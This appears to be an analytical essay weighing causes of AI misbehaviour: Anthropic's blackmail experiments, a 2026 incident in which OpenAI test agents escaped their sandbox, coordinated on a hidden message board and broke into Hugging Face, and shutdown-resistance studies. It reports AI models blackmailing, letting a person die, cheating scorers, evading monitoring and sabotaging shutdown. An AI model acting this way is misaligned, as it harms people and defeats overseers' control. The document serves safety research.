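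The researchers took the similar rates as a sign that the problem wasn't peculiar to one company. The models may well have failed for a shared reason, but it could be the scenario, which was the same for all of them, or their training, since their developers probably used much the same web text and similar chat-based safety training. The models differed more in a scenario where they could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The Institute for Law & AI reports that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. The scenario alone therefore didn't produce the worst behaviour.

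The researchers distinguished two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct was most likely when a model faced one or the other. If either pressure is enough by itself, removing only one may leave most of the blackmail in place. The main scenario includes both, because the new model will have different values. A tester can separate them by having the company install a replacement with the same goal, or by keeping the old model and changing the company's plans.

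Small changes in wording may matter too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi relays an informal test suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on one line in its instructions about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The test is weak evidence because it was informal, but anyone with access to the same model could easily repeat it.

Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in real use, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) points out. Compared with ordinary use, the scenario accounts for nearly all of Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate. But the same would be true of any failure that appears only in a specially built test, so we learn little about blackmail in particular from this comparison. Comparing the scenario with a version that omits the threat of replacement, or one line of the instructions,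 would be more useful.

### Three hypotheses

In *Teaching Claude Why*, its technical post of 8 May 2026, Anthropic considers three explanations for the blackmail:

1. Safety training accidentally rewarded it.
2. Other training, such as training in useful skills, generalised badly.
3. Safety training left a gap. Claude had not learned how to behave in such a scenario, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

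Anthropic now believes the third is "largely responsible". It thinks the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. Chat-based safety training like Claude 4's had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

The third hypothesis combines the expectations from pretraining with the gap in safety training. If this is right, better pretraining text or better safety training could each have prevented much of the blackmail, as either would in the invented table. Calling this combination "largely responsible" therefore ranks it above accidental rewards and bad generalisation, but doesn't rank pretraining above safety training.

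### What the experiments changed

Anthropic's first piece of evidence is the cancer-research test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better under its own name than under a random one. The researchers think that safety training shaped a character called Claude and that a different name partly detached the model from that character. The model still misbehaved quite often under its own name. The test changes only the context, so it can't show where the model's other expectations came from.

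To change those expectations, the researchers further trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had not been trained on the stories.

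That comparison shows that the extra training helped, but not which feature of the stories was responsible. A third model, trained on the same number of stories with no AI in them, would have helped to show whether it mattered that the stories were about AIs. Anthropic says it is still unsure what the training stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Other experiments changed the examples used in fine-tuning or added many more documents:

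| Change to training | Test | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| About three times as many examples with reasons | average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
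| Constitution documents and stories | blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The three tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model turning down similar opportunities, and were surprised by how little this helped. They then generated new examples using added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. For the datasets they rechecked, the results were similar when all were cut to the same size, so the improvement from the new examples didn't come simply from having more of them.

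The advice examples were much less like the tests. A user faced a dilemma, and Claude gave advice without having to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

The researchers also checked which steps in writing the advice mattered. Leaving out a step in which Claude improved the users' questions raised the misbehaviour rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out a step in which it rewrote the answers to fit the constitution raised the rate to 19%. Each result clearly compares the process with and without one step, so together they support ranking the rewriting step above the question step.

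Finally, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a smaller model towards harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout the training. So later training doesn't necessarily erase the effect of earlier documents, which makes it more plausible that expectations from pretraining could have lasted too.

### How well the evidence separates the hypotheses

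If safety training had rewarded blackmail, more safety training should have made the model misbehave more. Anthropic says in its public post that it tested this on a smaller model, using a scaled-down fine-tuning run focused on safety data. The misbehaviour rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for the data in that run.

It is much weaker evidence against the second explanation, that other training caused the behavior. The scaled-down run focused on safety data, and the later reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. Neither could show how large amounts of training in, say, programming would have affected the model's behavior.

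The 65% starting rate in the document experiment is better evidence. Those models had been through pretraining and a small amount of ordinary chat training, but not the full reinforcement learning that a commercial Claude model gets. They still blackmailed people most of the time, so full reinforcement learning was evidently not necessary for a high rate. It may still have had some influence, because the chat examples came from a model that was going through it.

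A model can also behave well in chat and badly as an agent for a different reason. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training made them behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. We would therefore expect a gap between chat and agentic work under the second hypothesis as well as the third.

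Anthropic tested the gap most directly by adding tools to its chat-based safety training. It also made the instructions more varied, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tools. In its introduction, Anthropic says this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but its detailed account describes a "small but significant" gain in how fast the model improved. The advice examples, which were chats that didn't require the model to act, had a much larger effect. So Claude may have lacked training in ethical reasoning more than training with tools.

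### From two factors to one

Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a shorter explanation that Anthropic gave on the social network X. The company believed that the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It added that its fine-tuning at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

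That second sentence compares the fine-tuning with no fine-tuning, whereas the technical explanation compares it with something better. Both can be true, since Claude's safety training made little difference to blackmail compared with no safety training, but its shortcomings mattered a great deal compared with training that included advice on dilemmas. Someone who reads only the shorter statement could easily conclude that safety training was unimportant.

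Some of the coverage simplified the explanation further. Leistner quotes the sentence about internet text without the one about fine-tuning. The Next Web quotes the first sentence without the word "original", which turns a claim about where the behaviour began into one about its whole cause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour "primarily the result of" training on such text, although the gap in safety training was half of the explanation in the technical post.

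The headlines left out more than the articles did. The Next Web describes the constrained scenario and doubts that the explanation is complete, and the opening of the Ars Technica report also discusses safety training. Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming the internet at large, but includes the sentence about fine-tuning. Naming internet text does place the cause outside the company, although Anthropic chose that text for pretraining, just as it chose the safety training.

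### From a remedy to a cause

Aspirin relieves many headaches, but few people would say a lack of aspirin causes them. The lack does matter in one sense, because a tablet would have stopped the pain. But we can't learn from the relief what started a headache or which of its causes mattered most.

New training can work by counteracting the cause of a behavior as well as by removing it. Anthropic cites the success of training Claude on stories and documents as evidence that Claude had fallen back on expectations from pretraining. But thousands of documents about a well-behaved Claude might still have helped if faulty rewards had taught it to blackmail people.

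The documents' success may be only weak evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. Suppose, for example, that they had a 90% chance of working if it did, and an 80% chance if it came from faulty rewards. Their success would then multiply the odds in favour of pretraining by only 90/80, or 1.125. The scaled-down run was more informative because the two explanations predicted different results. The misbehaviour rate should have risen if faulty rewards were the cause, but it did not rise.

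*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents in the style of pretraining text to break the association between cheating for rewards and being bad. This eliminated the broader misbehaviour, even though it had emerged during reinforcement learning. Pretraining may have supplied the association, but the documents' success doesn't make pretraining the main cause.

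A remedy's success also doesn't show that its absence was the main cause of Claude's blackmail, because several remedies worked. Reasoned examples, advice on dilemmas, and constitution documents with stories all reduced misbehaviour greatly, but the blackmail can't have had three main causes. Each success is evidence only of how far the rate falls when developers add that training.

Anthropic also added good text in its experiments without removing any bad text. These two changes can have very different effects, because removing portrayals of evil AIs might leave a model with few expectations about how an AI behaves under threat, whereas adding good stories gives it a pattern to follow.

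### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested both changes on small models in their alignment pretraining experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test scenarios, using blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers presented every scenario in eight formats, because the order and wording of the options can affect a small model's choice.

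To remove text, they used a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. It caught writing about AI in general, as well as negative references to intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and the researchers filled the gaps with other text from the same collection. To add text, they had language models write documents in which an AI faces a situation like those in the scenarios and acts well, on average about 2,800 documents for each article scenario. They also trained models with both changes. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the harmful option at these rates on the article scenarios:

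| Pretraining text | Without extra good examples | With extra good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 9% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 4% |

Removing the writing about AI lowered the rate by 14 points without extra good examples and by 5 points with them. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 points with ordinary text and by 27 points with the writing about AI filtered out. In this experiment, the lack of good examples mattered more than ordinary writing about AI, whether or not the other cause was also present. It also mattered more in scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

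Neither change matches the one Anthropic's public statement implies. The filter removed favourable and neutral writing about AI as well as stories of evil machines, so the 14 points don't measure the effect of those stories alone. The good examples were plentiful and closely related to the tests, which may be why their effect was so large.

Adding documents about misbehaving AIs comes closer to testing the statement, but the results depend on timing. Such documents had only a small effect on the article scenarios, and none on the others, when they were spread throughout pretraining. Adding about a tenth as many at the end raised the rate on the article scenarios to 74%. After fine-tuning, with no instruction about good conduct, the model with the late documents chose badly 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model and 27% for the one whose documents were spread throughout.

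These results are good evidence that text about misbehaving AIs can make a finished model worse. But the stories in ordinary web text are scattered throughout pretraining, as were the documents that left the finished model better behaved. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to correct in later training.

The experiment also gives little support to the idea that fiction is especially powerful. Adding stories about good AIs worked much worse than adding documents matched to the scenarios. The researchers suggest that this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because small models can't easily apply stories to high-stakes situations. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it used larger models and different tests.

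The models were also too small to use tools, so the experiment provides limited evidence about blackmail. The fine-tuning included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests and offensive content, not deception or resistance to shutdown. More relevant safety training might have reduced the remaining differences between the models.

### Which rankings the evidence supports

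Anthropic's evidence is strongest where it compares kinds of safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 started each comparison with the same average rate of misbehavior in the tests, and examples that gave ethical reasons lowered that rate far more than examples that only showed good conduct. Among these kinds of training, the content of the examples mattered more than their resemblance to the tests, since examples of giving advice worked so well despite resembling the tests less.

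The evidence doesn't show whether pretraining or safety training mattered more. Constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate by 46 points, from 65% to 19%, while advice lowered the average rate on the three tests by about 21 points, from 22% to about 1%. The documents produced the larger drop in percentage points, but the advice produced the larger proportional drop (about 95%, compared with 71%). Neither comparison is fair, because the experiments began with different models and used different tests. In both cases, Anthropic also added the material after pretraining and left the original text unchanged.

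The context can't be ranked against training as a whole either. Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate seems to nearly disappear either in ordinary use or when a newer Claude model replaces Opus 4 in the same scenario. In its public post, Anthropic reports a rate of zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Those models differ from Opus 4 in many ways, so the drop is not the effect of any single change. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained on scenarios resembling the test, and newer models may have been pretrained on published accounts of it.

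To test the public statement, Anthropic would have to pretrain a Claude model on the same text without the portrayals of evil AI, give it the original safety training and measure how much less often it blackmailed people. None of the experiments Anthropic describes does this. The closest comparison is between Tice and colleagues' small models. After both were fine-tuned and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model pretrained without most writing about AI did so 28% of the time.

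## How reports on the agent incidents of 2026 rank their causes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's blackmail tests had been set in a fictional company, but this break-in was real, and investigators had to explain a single large event that nobody had planned.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Many of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, some got online, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the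 attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Both organisations published the report, which describes a single investigation.

### The causes OpenAI lists

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI doesn't rank these three causes. A separate chapter on security adds unknown weaknesses in the surrounding software and indirect routes to the internet.

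OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and ready to work with other agents. Two of the three causes on OpenAI's list therefore come partly from fine-tuning, which is easy to miss when these traits are listed as events.

The evidence about impossible tasks is an association. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. But agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time. OpenAI doesn't report any run of the test without the unsolved tasks.

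The evidence about persistence is a little closer to an experiment. OpenAI gave agents different limits on how much they could reason, and those that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board, whatever its character. The word "persistence" covers both the reasoning limit, which is part of the deployment context, and the character trait, which comes from fine-tuning.

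OpenAI also reviewed records from the main model's training. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as common but had become more serious. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning strengthened the behaviour. To find out by how much, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one that had not received those rewards.

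### Research settings and production settings

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model breaks into out-of-bounds infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that in preliminary tests, the rate of break-ins could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the lighter instructions used in research.

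This is a removal effect, and a very large one. It shows that deployment context can make an enormous difference to such behaviour, but it leaves several things open:

- OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.
- It doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, so it may have tested a different one.
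- It says that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one.
- It gives no absolute rates. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% would both fit.

Even a 99% reduction in break-ins wouldn't show that the context mattered more than the other causes, because removing the impossible tasks might have prevented nearly as many.

Comparing its products with its research set-up suits OpenAI, which sells Codex and has an interest in showing that the products are safer. Customers also have good reason to want this comparison. But the comparison can't explain why this model behaved as it did when other models might have stayed within bounds under the same research instructions.

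OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A newer system that monitors agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are about alerts, and whether an alert would have prevented the attack depends on how people would have responded.

### The warnings and the July repair

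Staff had received an earlier alert on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. An internal team had seen agents using such a board in May.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens with these missed warnings. OpenAI describes them in its chronology but leaves them out of its "confluence of events", and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Axios took its facts from OpenAI's report, so the two accounts use the same evidence but select different causes.

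How much the failure to stop the run mattered depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. If it had ended these tests for good on 27 June, the July attack would almost certainly not have happened. A short pause would probably have achieved much less. OpenAI did pause its cybersecurity tests in early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy of the service, which erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

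That repair was close to an experiment. It suggests that no single weakness in the service had a large removal effect, because the agents could find another, just as Billy's stone would have broken the bottle without Suzy's. Similarly, there would probably have been a board without the agent that founded the main one on 8 July, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier.

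The repair also shows how hard it is to weigh the model's disposition against the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. An earlier failure of safeguards may therefore have helped create the disposition that later safeguards failed to contain. If so, an investigator who attributes the disposition entirely to fine-tuning understates the effect of the earlier failure.

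### The scope of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. These covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI asked them to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators concluded that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The agents could organise large joint projects because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at once, some with enough budget to run for days. This account is plausible and based on many records, but it doesn't rank the causes. The agreement let the investigators assess only the task, not the training or the safeguards, so their report can't show whether the task mattered most.

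The investigators also could not run the research model, so they could not change a factor and try again. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

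OpenAI drew partly on this investigation for its own report, so the two reports' agreement about impossible tasks is weaker support than agreement between two independent inquiries would have been.

### The agents' reasons

The reports differ over what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had described the motive similarly in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

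The main evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI classifier labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had little time to check these labels.

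To tell how much each reason mattered, we would need to see how often agents attacked when only one of them applied. We can't tell by counting reasons, since either might have been enough by itself.

One such test would be easy to set up. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. If the instructions had told them that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, many agents might have submitted the answers they had and stopped. Their false belief may therefore have had a large removal effect, although it isn't on OpenAI's list of causes.

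Knowing what the agents hoped to gain also doesn't explain why they were willing to break into another company to get it. Their reasoning is evidence against one explanation, that they misunderstood the limits of the task. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, and the investigators found none that thought it was an intended part of the test.

### Who is speaking

Between July and August, OpenAI changed its account of which models drove the incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first account, in which a combination of models, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, drove the incident. In its August summary, OpenAI says that an internal research model was the primary driver and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

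The new emphasis associates the incident less closely with OpenAI's products, but it also fits the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. That share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't show how much more likely the research model was to attack. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that several organisations revised their accounts and argues for dated corrections, which let readers see what changed and why.

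Anthropic also disclosed incidents on 30 July, as did Meta in August, and both named misconfigured tests as a cause. In Meta's case, the test belonged to a partner. A configuration error may well have been necessary for the harm, since an agent that can't reach real systems can't damage them. But that is true of almost any escape from a test, so it doesn't show how much the model's disposition mattered. To judge that, an outsider would need to run other models through the same faulty test and count how many stayed within bounds.

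A company's interest in a particular explanation is a reason to ask for the comparison of causes that supports it, though the explanation may still be true. Incident reports seldom include such a comparison.

### A controlled test of shutdown resistance

Researchers at Google DeepMind made such a comparison for a much simpler failure. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had given models a set of problems and a script that would shut them down before they finished. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have prioritised finishing the problems over allowing the shutdown.

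Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up. The model's reasoning suggested that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the instructions that complying with a shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. The unclear priority therefore had the largest possible removal effect for this model in this test.

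The result doesn't rule out a drive for self-preservation, because a clear order might override one. The model's reasoning is better evidence of whether it has such a drive. Even if a model resists shutdown only to finish its work, that reason could apply to almost any task.

Clearer instructions worked better on some models than on others. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a later Palisade test in which the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Much the same change removed all of the resistance in one model and none in another. The Palisade researchers thought neither ambiguity nor a survival drive could fully explain the resistance.

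*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models' behaviour differed substantially and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. They were also less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This matters for OpenAI's Codex experiment, which relied partly on a system prompt. Because models differ, a hundredfold reduction in one is weak evidence about the size of the effect in another.

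A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, left open whether greater pressure could bring the resistance back without making the instructions ambiguous again. Later studies have given mixed results on whether models scheme only when instructions stress their goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the instructions didn't stress the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't stress it either, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials. Stressing the goal may be nearly necessary for models to scheme to protect themselves, but not to protect other models.

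### Reruns that would test the ranking

OpenAI has kept the research model in restricted storage, so it could still test the causes of the Hugging Face attack. It would need a sealed copy of the test environment with an imitation of Hugging Face inside, and it would have to change one factor at a time:

| Suspected cause | Change for the rerun |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | use only tasks with a known valid solution |
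| Long working time | lower the limit on reasoning |
| Messages between agents | give each agent its own copy of the shared service |
| Research instructions | use the Codex instructions and keep the research software |
| Research software | use the Codex software and keep the research instructions |
| False belief about the scorer | tell the agents what the scorer checks |
| Rewards for cheating in training | use a copy saved before cheating became more common |

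The last comparison is the hardest to interpret, because an earlier copy of the model would also be less skilled and might fail to break in for that reason. For the other comparisons, OpenAI could publish the rate of attacks before and after each change. Outside researchers could check the ranking without seeing the model's weights if they could run the model and choose some of the changes themselves.

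They would also have to decide what counts as one trial. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a first way into Hugging Face's data, and more than 90% were soon afterwards. Since the agents influenced one another, 700 attackers provide much less evidence than 700 independent runs would. For a fair test, they would rerun the whole group several times for each change and count each rerun as one trial.
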